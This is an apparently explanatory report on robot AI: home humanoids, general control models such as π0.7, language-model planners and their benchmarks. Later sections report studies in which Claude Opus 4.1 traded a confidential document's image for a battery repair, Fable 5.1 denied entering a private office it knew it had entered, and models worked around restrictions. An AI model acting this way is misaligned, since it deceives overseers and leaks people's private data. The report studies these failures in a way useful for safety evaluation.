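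*Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes the new hands 1X has since developed, which have touch sensors and can control how hard they press. These should help with glassware, but Vargas still concluded in July that NEO needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

### Privacy

NEO's operators may see more of a home than Weave's remote staff do, because NEO can walk into a bedroom or past an open letter. Guests and children may appear on camera without having agreed to be filmed.

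1X said at the launch that an operator could connect only with the owner's approval, and that owners could mark areas as off limits and have people blurred in the video. These protections are sensible if they work, but blurring people does not hide private belongings such as medicine. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, also said that the company needs data from customers' homes to improve the product.

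If Figure's robots learn to work alone, fewer strangers would see inside customers' homes. But more than 100,000 people a week now record their own homes and workplaces to train the robots. Figure also lets households book a contributor to do their chores while filming.

### The risk of injury

NEO weighs about 30 kg and has a soft body under a washable cover, which makes a collision less dangerous. According to the manufacturer's figures that Mchunu lists, it walks at 1.4 metres a second. Its energy of motion is then

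E = ½mv² = ½ × 30 × 1.4² ≈ 29 joules

A fall is more serious. If the robot's centre of mass is about 0.84 metres up, half its height, toppling to the floor releases

E = mgh = 30 × 9.8 × 0.84 ≈ 250 joules

or more than eight times as much. An industrial arm can usually make itself safe by cutting power to its motors, but a standing humanoid that does this may fall on whoever is beside it. 1X also says that NEO can lift up to 70 kg, so people near it depend on the software to limit its force.

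Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025. He alleges that it fired him after he warned executives that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Figure says it dismissed him for "poor performance" and will discredit his claims in court. No court has yet tried the claims. Adcock says that Figure will sell to consumers only once it has proved that the robots are safe and reliable, and that it will probably lease them.

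The 56% success rate is a poor measure of safety. A towel left outside the basket and a moment when someone had to stop the robot each count as one failure, but only the second might have hurt someone.

### Dependence on remote workers

Remote operators let 1X offer chores that its software can't yet do, but they are expensive. Suppose a rented NEO works four hours a day, roughly one battery charge, or 120 hours a month. If people operate it half the time, the $499 monthly rent can pay them about $8 an hour, and only if none of it goes toward the robot itself. If they operate it 8% of the time, as with Weave's robots in the laundromat, the rent comes to about $52 for each hour they work. 1X therefore has to improve the software quickly, limit how much help operators give, or hire them where wages are low.

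Customers depend on those operators too. Many people may want the dishes done at the same time in the evening, and operators can't control a robot in a home that has lost its internet connection. If 1X ran short of staff or closed, someone who had paid $20,000 would be left with only the chores NEO could do by itself.

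## One control model for many kinds of robot

Most of the robots described so far run on software made for one machine or one job. Figure trained three versions of Helix 2.5 for a single humanoid, one for each chore. Companies building general control models want to replace all of this software with one network. They argue that a model trained on many robots and tasks will do better than separate models, and will need little new data to run a new machine.

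One attraction of a shared control model is that it could need fewer recordings to train. A company with ten kinds of robot and 20 tasks would need 200 sets of recordings if each combination of robot and task needed its own. If a model could learn each robot once and each task once, it would need only 30. That works only if learning a task such as folding on one robot helps the model do it on another, which researchers call cross-embodiment transfer.

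### How one network fits different bodies

A network normally has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, but robots differ in how many joints and cameras they have. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, used a list of 18 numbers, enough for the largest robot in its data: 12 for the joints of two arms, two for the grippers, and four for a moving base and an adjustable torso. A robot with a single six-jointed arm and a gripper needed only seven, so the software filled the other 11 places with zeros. It also made the network ignore the slots for any cameras the robot lacked.

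The same number can still mean different things on different robots. If a straight arm of length r turns at the shoulder by an angle θ, measured in radians, its hand moves a distance

d = r·θ

A 10-degree turn moves the hand about 10 cm on an arm 0.6 metres long and 15 cm on one of 0.85 metres. A policy that copied joint movements from the short arm to the long one would miss the shirt. The network has to learn which movements suit which arm, using the camera pictures and joint readings to tell the arms apart.

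A model can instead output the position the robot's hand should reach and leave a conventional program to work out the joint angles. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gave Physical Intelligence's earlier models no clear advantage on a new body, even though "10 cm to the left" means the same on every robot. This may be because the best way to approach an object also depends on the arm's shape.

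### π0.7 and the two industrial arms

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters and keeps the basic design of π0.6. It can also use up to six earlier pictures from each camera, and it accepts a much more detailed prompt. Besides the task, the prompt can specify the next step, the speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the movement contains a mistake. These labels extend the idea behind π\*0.6's "Advantage: positive". The company can train on clumsy recordings as long as it labels them, and then ask for quality 5 and no mistakes when the robot works.

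The prompt can also include pictures of what each camera should see when the current step is complete. A second network, with 14 billion parameters, generates these pictures and makes new ones when the step changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first. The pictures help with an unfamiliar robot because the second network can generate an image of the new arm holding a shirt even if nobody has recorded it doing so.

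Physical Intelligence tested transfer on a pair of UR5e industrial arms that it had never recorded folding laundry. These arms are longer and much heavier than the ones on which the company had recorded most of its folding. They have different grippers and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. They also take 20 commands a second instead of 50, so a chunk of 50 movements lasts 2.5 seconds instead of one.

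For comparison, it asked ten of its own teleoperators to fold a shirt with the same arms. These operators were in its top 2% by experience, with an average of 375 hours. They knew the lighter robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5es. Each made three attempts without practicing first. Both the people and the software started with the shirt flat on the table.

| Who controlled the arms | Average progress through the task | Success rate |
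|---|---|---|
| π0.7, with generated pictures | 85.6% | 80% |
| Experienced teleoperators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

The two success rates are nearly identical, but the human one is imprecise, because an 80% success rate over 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 63% to 90%. The description of the study doesn't give the robot's number of attempts. The human figure of 80.6% also doesn't quite match 30 attempts, since 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. It would match 25 successes in 31 attempts, so there may have been one extra trial.

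The comparison shows that π0.7 could do a job for which the company would otherwise have had to collect recordings on an awkward machine. Ai and colleagues suggest developing skills on cheap, light arms and then transferring those skills to industrial ones. The comparison does not show that π0.7 folds as well as a person. Someone using their own hands would fold a flat T-shirt almost every time, and the operators would probably have improved with an hour's practice.

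The way π0.7 gripped the cloth is good evidence that it did more than repeat recorded movements. Operators of the lighter robot often tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table. On the UR5es, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better.

### What the model had seen of those arms

Physical Intelligence had already listed single and paired UR5es among the robots in π0's training data in 2024. For π0.7 it also had recordings of the paired arms putting a bag into a backpack and organising plastic containers. The model had therefore learned from these arms doing other tasks and from other arms folding clothes. It was able to fold clothes with the UR5es even though its training data had no recordings of them doing so.

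A manufacturer with a newly designed arm has no recordings of it doing any task. The folding test provides little evidence of how well π0.7 would control such an arm, or how many recordings the model would need. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for a general control model, since half of the claim is that such a model needs little data for a new machine.

π0.7 filled other empty squares too. In one test, the company had recorded a light two-armed robot putting a shirt into a bag, with one hand holding the bag open. It then gave the job to a single UR5e. The longer arm could reach over and put the shirt in without a second hand, and π0.7 did so much more successfully than earlier models. Transfer in the other direction, from the paired UR5es to the lighter robot, was easier, and π0.6 already managed it well.

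According to Ai and colleagues, success rates often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data but fall to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The researchers say they can't be certain which tasks are new, because the dataset is so large that it may include a similar movement under another name.

For some longer tasks, a person can make up for missing recordings by coaching the robot in words. The company had no robot recordings of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, but π0.7 could do it when someone gave it instructions one step at a time. The researchers then trained a second policy to give those instructions, and the robot did about as well without a person coaching it. One researcher said that an early air fryer test succeeded 5% of the time, then 95% after about half an hour spent rewording the instructions, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence,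 a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*. That is far less work than recording hundreds of demonstrations, though a customer might take longer to find the right words.

### Whether one model beats the specialists

On tasks that Physical Intelligence had recorded, π0.7 did about as well as the specialised versions of π\*0.6 at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, though it had no further training for any of these jobs. It built more boxes and folded more mixed laundry per hour than those versions did.

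But π0.7 had learned from those specialists. Its training data included attempts that π\*0.6 made while practising, along with other recordings from the company's tests of earlier models. A version trained without such data did worse on every one of these tasks. The result shows that one network can hold the skills of several specialists, but not that the company could have skipped training them.

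The Toyota Research Institute comparison that Epoch AI cites avoids this problem. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) compares a general model with policies trained from scratch on one task each. The team trained the general model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from over 500 of the institute's own tasks and from public robot data. In the real-robot tests, the policies ran in random order, evaluators did not know which one they were watching, and staff used an overlay on the camera picture to help them put every object back in the same place. Each policy had 50 attempts per task on real robots and usually 200 in simulation.

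The simulation results for 16 tasks that were in the general model's training data show where it helped:

| General model compared with single-task policies | Clearly better | No clear difference | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, usual conditions | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| No further training, changed conditions | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Further training on the task, usual conditions | 3 | 12 | 1 |
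| Further training on the task, changed conditions | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Without further training, the general model was no better overall than the specialists. On real robots it was clearly worse in three of eight comparisons and clearly better in none. Toyota's researchers later found an error in how they had scaled the training data, which may have worsened the model's performance.

With further training on each task, the general model matched or beat the specialists in almost every comparison, but under the usual conditions most of those results showed no clear difference. A real difference of up to roughly ten percentage points could go undetected with 200 attempts per policy, or about twenty points with 50 attempts. The general model's advantage was much clearer when the researchers changed the conditions. For a robot in a home or a busy warehouse, doing better under changed conditions matters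 more than a small gain in the laboratory.

The general model also needed less new data. On five difficult simulated tasks that were not in its earlier training, it matched a single-task policy with less than 30% of the demonstrations. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, the single-task policy never set the whole table, even when trained on all the demonstrations, and the general model got further with 15% of them.

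A broadly trained model can still do poorly on a particular task. After further training, the general model turned a cup upside down in 33.5% of 200 simulated attempts, less often than the specialist or its own earlier version. In 89 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position. A company that adopts a general model therefore has to test it on each job.

### What has changed since early 2026

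In early 2026 Epoch AI reported that developers still got the best results on the hardest tasks by training their general models further on specific tasks. It also found that robots could not yet do the hardest tasks reliably enough for widespread commercial use with any method. The manipulation jobs that robots did commercially, such as warehouse picking, were simpler, and purpose-built systems already did them well.

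π0.7 came out in April and changes part of this picture. Physical Intelligence no longer needs a separate version of its model for each of its hardest demonstrations. It does still need recordings of those tasks, which now go into the general training instead of a second stage. Other developers, including Figure and Generalist, have kept the second stage.

Public rankings also suggest that general models remain unreliable across a wide range of work. Alibaba's robot model came first in RoboChallenge, a benchmark on real robots, with a 45% task success rate, according to TechRadar's *Look out Nvidia*. The Chinese company Spirit AI led another ranking, RoboArena, with its Spirit v1.6 model, ahead of NVIDIA's DreamZero and the older π0.5. *不止Kimi K3，北京AI正在补上Action拼图* (江, 2026), an admiring article about Beijing's AI companies, also says that a Spirit AI robot succeeds more than 99% of the time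 on a production line at the battery maker CATL. Both success rates can be right, because a factory robot repeats the same job instead of facing the changing tasks of a benchmark.

### Skild AI, Gemini Robotics and GR00T

Physical Intelligence relies heavily on recordings from real robots. Three of its main competitors have taken different approaches:

| | Skild AI | Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics | NVIDIA's GR00T |
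|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive data | Large simulations of many robot bodies | Images and text behind Google's Gemini models | Over 400,000 hours of first-person human video for GR00T 2 |
| Design | One controller that adapts to a changed body as it moves | A vision-language-action model, with a separate planner called Gemini Robotics-ER | The first version was an open vision-language-action model for humanoids |
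| Published results | Keeps moving with jammed motors or missing limbs | Plugs in and removes power, USB and network cables | Progress through 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70% |

Skild comes closest to testing the part of the claim that π0.7 leaves open. A robot with a locked knee or a lost leg effectively has a new body, and Epoch AI reports that Skild's model can adapt to such damage while the robot is running. Simulation suits this work because a program can generate robots of many shapes and break them without damaging real hardware. But simulation models walking much more accurately than fingers handling cloth, so adapting to a damaged leg is only weak evidence that the model could fold a shirt with an unfamiliar hand.

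Skild's demonstrations with hands are less convincing. Its robot put a pair of earphones into their charging case, correcting them when they were misaligned, but seemed to take at least three times as long as a person. Skild didn't show the robot handling other objects or working in other places. The company says it taught a robot to water plants with less than an hour of human demonstrations, which would support the claim that its model needs little data, but it has released very little footage.

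Gemini Robotics starts with broad knowledge from images and text, which helps a robot understand an unusual request or recognise an object, but not judge how hard to push a plug. Google updated the models in November 2026 to make them learn faster, and said it was testing them on humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines, according to InternetUA's *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. The carmaker's involvement is a good sign, but a trial doesn't show that the robots can do routine production work.

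NVIDIA's human video covers far more activities than robots have tried. The reported GR00T 2 figures are the only ones in the table that measure performance across many tasks, though they count progress rather than completed tasks. The three sets of results come from different tests, so they can't show which approach is best.

### What more data buys

Toyota's researchers measured the effect of general training data. They trained models on a quarter, half, or all of the institute's own tasks, or on all of them plus public recordings. Then they gave each model 15% of the available data for five new simulated tasks. Progress on the new tasks rose with each increase in general training data. The differences shrank when the models had plenty of data for the new task, so broad training helps most when task recordings are scarce.

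The last of those steps offers some support for transfer between robot bodies, because the public recordings came from other laboratories' robots. But the recordings also added new tasks and more hours of data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having more kinds of robot.

The quality and variety of training data matter as well as the quantity. Ai and colleagues sorted their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and neatness, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Models given labels for speed and quality kept improving as worse recordings were added. Without the labels, more data could make a model worse, presumably because it learned to imitate the slow and careless folding too.

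In another experiment, they found that removing the fifth of the company's robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. A thousand more hours of T-shirt data would therefore probably help a general model less than a thousand hours of chores it has not seen. Neither these experiments nor Figure's with human video provide a formula for the success rate on a new robot. To get one, researchers would have to vary the number of different bodies in the training data while keeping the hours and tasks the same.

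### DeepSeek and Moonshot enter the field

Two Chinese companies best known for language models, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are recruiting researchers to build models for robots. DeepSeek advertised positions in early December 2026. Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026) reports that one position requires an understanding of robot data, model training and robot control, and that the work includes improving models based on tests in simulation or on real robots. Moonshot had started approaching employees of robotics companies by September, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *消息称Kimi或入局具身智能领域* (2026). InternetUA's summary says Moonshot already has a small team.

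Experience with large models should help both companies with training and with understanding instructions, but they have less of an advantage in data. In a research note quoted in The Star's *China’s humanoid robot makers pivot from ‘body’ to ‘brain’* (2026), Morgan Stanley analysts named robot foundation models and the supply of physical-world data as the main bottlenecks for humanoids.

DeepSeek may get some of that data through partners. It bought 140.8 million yuan (about $21 million) of shares in the robot maker Unitree's IPO, and the two companies agreed to develop models for humanoids together. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek invests 140.8 million yuan in Unitree's Shanghai IPO*, Unitree will favour DeepSeek when buying model training, and DeepSeek will favour Unitree when buying robots. 凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek has since invested in Grid Robotics and, reportedly, Winverse AI.

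凤凰网 also says that robot makers mostly focus on making their own machines run reliably, while the industry hopes that the language model companies will produce one model for many makers' robots. DeepSeek's agreement with Unitree gives it access to a large manufacturer's machines, but a model trained mainly on those machines might transfer poorly to other makers' robots. Both DeepSeek and Moonshot were still building their teams in December, so there is nothing yet to compare with π0.7.

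### Ukraine's robots and Amazon's fleet

There is no public evidence that a general model of this kind runs the robots Ukraine uses in the war. People drive most of the ground robots, and the systems that Tencore and the Lava regiment have tested handle only driving. The Fourth Law's guidance module works on drones from several manufacturers, but it doesn't need a general model because an FPV drone already has a flight controller that turns steering commands into motor speeds. The module can therefore send much the same commands to different drones.

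Cost and communications also make a model like π0.7 hard to use at the front. Physical Intelligence runs it on an H100, a data-centre processor that has typically sold for more than the $13,000 price of a TerMIT. Generating the pictures of the near future takes four more H100s, and each set still takes 1.25 seconds. The robot would have to carry this equipment or send its video to a data centre over the kind of link that Russian forces jam. A smaller model might avoid the problem, but a tracked vehicle that carries water would gain little from being able to handle cloth and cups.

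General models do not run most of Amazon's fleet either. Epoch AI notes that most of the company's million robots have limited autonomy, and DeepFleet, which Amazon calls a foundation model, only forecasts their traffic. The Sparrow robot arm does use foundation models, but all robot arms together make up less than one per cent of the fleet.

Amazon also has less reason than most companies to want a general control model. If the software for a shelf-carrying robot cost $50 million to write (an assumed figure), that would be $50 per robot across a million robots. A laundromat with two robots can't spread the cost that way, and neither can a packing company whose customers all want something different. Businesses like these, including Weave and Ultra, are the ones now paying for general models, and they still keep people ready to take over.

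## Language models that plan for robots

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 could load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person told it each step in turn. A planner, usually a language model that also accepts images, gives such instructions in place of the person. It takes a request and uses images from the robot's cameras to split the goal into steps. For each step, it sends a short written instruction to the policy, which moves the robot. The planner then checks the result and tries again if the step failed.

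Developers use two layers partly because large language models are slow. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve such models on robots for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Controlling a legged robot's joints directly takes about 83 commands a second, and the language models managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. That is far too slow to keep a robot upright, but fast enough to choose the next garment from a heap.

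### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google DeepMind has documented its planner in more detail than most companies have documented theirs. The newest version, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), came out on 30 July 2026. It is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, according to the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). It accepts text, pictures, video and sound, and outputs only text.

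A language model's text output can't drive a motor directly, so developers give the planner tools, which are functions it can call by writing their names and inputs. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), a tool can be a vision-language-action model, a navigation program, Google Search or anything else the developer defines. In one demonstration with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, the planner called Spot's built-in functions to make it fetch a snack.

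Search is useful when a request depends on facts the cameras can't show. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, which describes an earlier version, gives the example of sorting rubbish into compost, recycling and trash. The planner first has to look up the local rules.

### One request, exchange by exchange

Suppose a two-armed robot stands at a table with a heap of clothes and three empty baskets, and its owner asks it to sort the laundry by colour. This example is invented, but it includes only the kinds of exchange that Google describes.

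1. Before any request, the developer has given the planner three tools. One passes an instruction to the policy, one stops the robot, and one puts a question to the owner.
2. The planner receives the request and live video of the table. The owner hasn't said how many groups to make, so the planner settles on whites, darks and colours, with a basket for each.
3. It calls the policy with the text "put the white T-shirt in the left basket". The policy then moves the arms, one action chunk after another.
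4. While the arms move, the planner follows the video, estimates how far the step has got and picks the next garment.
5. The shirt drops into the basket. The planner marks the step as complete and calls the policy again, this time for a black sock and the middle basket.
6. The sock slips out of the gripper and lands beside the basket. The planner detects the failure in the video and tells the policy to pick the sock up from the table. The shirt stays where it is, because only the failed step needs repeating.
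7. A shirt with red and white stripes fits two of the groups. The planner asks the owner, who wants it with the colours.
8. The owner reaches into the heap to rescue a jumper. The planner calls the stop tool, and resumes only when the owner has moved away.
9. When the table is empty, the planner checks the baskets, reports that the job is done and makes no further calls.

The planner sends the policy only a sentence and gets only pictures back. The sentence can't specify how hard to grip a sock, so a good plan doesn't help if the policy can't grasp socks. The division of work between the two can vary. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that in version 1.5 the policy could itself split a long step into shorter ones.

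### What checking adds, and how good it is

Checking matters because small failure rates add up over a long job. Let p be the chance that the policy completes a step, and d the chance that the planner notices a failure. With one retry, which is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, the chance of completing the step is

P = p + (1 − p)·d·p

If a robot sorts each garment correctly 90% of the time, and its planner detects 90% of failures and retries once, the success rate per garment rises to 98.1%. The chance of sorting all 12 garments in a heap rises from 28% to 79%. This calculation leaves out false alarms, in which the planner repeats a step that had already worked.

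Hansen and Xu report two measurements of this ability. In the first, ER 2 had to sort each frame of a video into one of five bands of task completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%. It was right 57.4% of the time, against 20% for guessing. That is better than the other models Google tested, but a planner with this accuracy will often misjudge how far along a job is. In the second, it had to find an important moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A second's delay could easily overfill a cup, though it hardly matters when a shirt falls into a basket.

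Google also tested the system with three different lower layers: a policy on a real robot, a policy in simulation, and a person teleoperating the robot on the planner's instructions. The third test helps isolate planning errors, because a skilled person rarely drops things and most of the remaining failures must come from the plan. ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that ER 2 can now more reliably handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

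### When a planner interferes with a good policy

Berman and colleagues gave language models closer control over a policy than Google's design does. On 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct proposed each movement of a robot arm, and a language model could accept, change or replace it.

When the language models moved the arm by themselves, even the best completed only 5.5% of attempts. They all did much better with MolmoAct, but still worse than MolmoAct alone, because they overrode movements that would have worked. This lowered the success rate more for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in most of the tests, than for the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6, because Mythos Preview overrode MolmoAct more often.

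The researchers then added three tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of its attempts, and several other models completed some. Each model made only 36 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but it makes sense that supervision helps where the policy is weak and interferes where it is strong. A planner that sends only a written instruction for each step, as ER 2 does, has fewer chances to disrupt a good movement.

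Newer models may need the lower layer less. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The results were very good after five rounds. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by the data company Toloka in which Astra steered a two-armed robot from camera images. It succeeded 90% of the time on a test of selecting objects, compared with 30% for conventional control software. On an easier test, where Astra had to choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded only 25% of the time. Direct control cost about $5 per attempt and needed adjustments for the model's delay, so a cheap, fast policy is still useful.

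### Project Fetch, with and without people

A language model can also write the robot's software in advance. In June 2026 Anthropic repeated an experiment in which people had programmed a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. This time Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, compare the times for the four tasks that both of the earlier human teams had completed:

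| Who programmed the robot | Total time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Four people without Claude, August 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Four people with Claude, August 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The tasks included getting data from the robot's camera and lidar. In 2025, Opus 4.1 working alone had got stuck connecting to the robot, so Claude had improved a great deal in under a year. The comparison with the eight people makes Claude look somewhat better than it is, because none of them was a roboticist, and an expert would not have needed three hours.

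The original experiment, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), measured how much Claude helped beginners. The company randomly divided eight employees into two teams, one with Claude and one without. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Two teams on one day are weak evidence for the exact size of the benefit. The team without Claude also wrongly ruled out the easiest way to connect to the robot and lost hours before the organisers gave it a hint.

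Neither the teams nor Opus 4.7 produced a program that could bring the ball back. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control. People using a hand controller could nudge the ball back because they saw it roll off course and corrected the next push. One Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the robot was capable of the task.

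### Butter-Bench

In October 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot. The robot had no arms and already had software for mapping rooms and avoiding obstacles, which removed almost all the difficulty of movement. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which the models had to deliver butter to someone in an office. They could call tools for driving, turning, taking photographs, viewing a map and messaging people.

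Six models tried each task five times. Three people then did the same tasks by teleoperation, with the same tools and no advance knowledge of the building.

| Task | Average of the six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
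| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of at most 4 metres | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 40%, compared with 95% for people. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, then Google's newest planner, scored 27%, and Sharrock and colleagues conclude that training for robotics had not improved its practical judgment. But Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 in 8 of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

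The gap between models and people is much too large to be due to luck, but some individual scores are misleading. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on route planning even though it kept choosing points in a straight line through walls. After enough failed attempts, the robot had drifted around the corner and close enough to the kitchen to count. In the package task, the same model picked out the right bag as the likely one, got lost while trying to look more closely and stopped without answering. Andon Labs scored that as a failure, although it is good for a robot to check before answering.

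All six models are more than a year old. Later models are clearly better at handling robots, but some of the same weaknesses remained in 2026.

### Perception, spatial reasoning and movement

Berman and colleagues tried to find the cause of the failures by giving the models extra information. For the simulated robot arm, depth maps and coloured outlines of objects made little difference, but a cursor helped a lot. The model could move the cursor over the picture and ask what was under it and how far away that was. With this tool, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. For a simulated robot dog, a compass reading improved every model's results.

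Older Claude models did better when the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions, which suggests that the models interpreted images poorly. Newer models did slightly worse without the pictures. They can extract more from an image than a description contains, but they often lose track of where the robot is and which way it faces.

Practice helps only a little. Mythos Preview could plan a short L-shaped walk from a map after one example, but on a longer course neither it nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs.

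The physical robot dog failed in similar ways. None of the models that Berman and colleagues tried could take it once around an office corridor, because they missed openings or miscounted turns. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the target table's reflection in a glass door and headed for the door. Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin ahead but judged it to be to the left of the robot's path, and the dog walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a separate indoor drone test by Andon Labs, in which the best of 15 models could detect and follow its target but represented the rooms so poorly that it flew at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

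Errors in spatial reasoning cause many of the worst failures. Movement matters most when contact is delicate, as with the beach ball. A good control policy can handle much of that movement, but it can't correct a planner that is wrong about where the robot is in the building.

### Steps that no person listed

In the laundry example, the owner made one request, and the planner chose the three groups and the order of the garments and decided to ask about the stripes. No person had listed these subgoals. Earlier software also broke jobs into parts, but programmers had written the possible parts beforehand, as with the fixed procedure in Tencore's AI KIT. A language model can produce a step that nobody considered. The version of Proteus that Amazon is testing would have some of this freedom when it works out priorities from a typed request.

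Letting a robot make its own decisions during a job makes it more useful, since its owner can't foresee every situation, but also harder to supervise. If a job involves 200 decisions in five minutes, a person approving each one would have 1.5 seconds per decision. In practice, people can approve the overall plan, set limits beforehand and keep a way to stop the robot.

In Butter-Bench, one model sensibly tried to warn people about some stairs, but it misjudged a movement while driving the robot closer to photograph them, and the robot went over the edge. Earlier, a model had directed the robot down stairs because its instructions didn't mention that the robot had wheels. The model avoided stairs once that fact was added, but Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody could list every such limit for a more complex machine.

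Another worry is that a planner might work around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes done this when working as software agents, but that is not evidence about robots.

### Testing planners for physical safety

Conventional safety systems limit a robot's speed and force. A planner also needs to recognise when an instruction is dangerous in context, because a robot moving gently and accurately can still pour bleach into a drinking glass. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this kind of judgment.

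The newest, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with ER 2. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the test covers limits on weight and reach, and decisions about whether to stop or continue. For instance, a planner for an arm that can lift 3 kg should not tell it to lift a 10 kg box, even if the owner asks. Part of an earlier version, ASIMOV-2.0, uses videos and scores the point at which a model predicts that someone should intervene.

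Google reports that ER 2 beats ER 1.6 and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In its tests, the planner stopped a humanoid when a person came close and restarted it once the area was clear. But predicting the right moment in a video is easier than stopping a real machine in time. According to the survey, no benchmark yet measures the whole delay on a robot. ER 2's average timing error on other events was 0.96 seconds, long enough for a person walking at a normal speed of 1.4 metres a second to cover 1.3 metres. A robot near people therefore needs a fast sensor that can stop it without waiting for the planner. Google DeepMind's terms forbid using ER 2 for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport.

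Sharrock and colleagues tested how planners behave under pressure by making it appear that the robot's battery was low and its charger broken. They then offered the models a repair in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture but described the screen as an email inbox, so it may not have recognised what it was sharing.

Poor perception can undermine safety training in other ways too. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written questions and then with each model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in writing, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs.

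In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although, by the researchers' account, it knew or suspected that it had. This result is harder to attribute to the cameras. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't show how often such failures would happen in a home. But a developer who had tested the models only in writing would have expected almost no failures in these situations.

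## How autonomous these systems are, and whether they are becoming agents

While controlling a simulated robot, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office. Unlike a mistake about the task, such as bringing the wrong object, this denial raises the question of whether these machines are starting to pursue goals that nobody assigned. The answer depends partly on what the machines do and partly on what counts as an agent. The table covers what they do, using the six questions about goals, objects, interventions, lost links, learning and lasting aims.

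| Case | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the object | How much people step in | If the link or operator is gone | Learns from its own experience | Goal that outlasts the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robots in Ukraine | Commander and operator | Operator | Usually drive throughout; software drove 93% of one mapped route | Most stop or go out of control; a few follow a prepared response | No sign of it | None known |
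| Attack drones in Ukraine | Person who launches | Usually the pilot; software in a few cases | Pilot flies until the last 500 metres with TFL-1 | Finish the attack after lock-on | Not in flight | None known |
| Amazon's mobile robots | Amazon, to fill orders | Fleet software | No drivers; rate of help unpublished | Unpublished | No; recordings train DeepFleet | None known |
| Warehouse arms | The warehouse, to fill orders | The order for Vulcan; software for Robin | Did 28.5% of Vulcan's requests; controlled Ultra's robots about 3.6% of the time | Unpublished | Between versions | None known |
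| Laundry folders | Owner or laundromat | Policy | Controlled Weave's robot 8% of the time | Stop within about a second if the model runs in a data centre | Between versions | None known |
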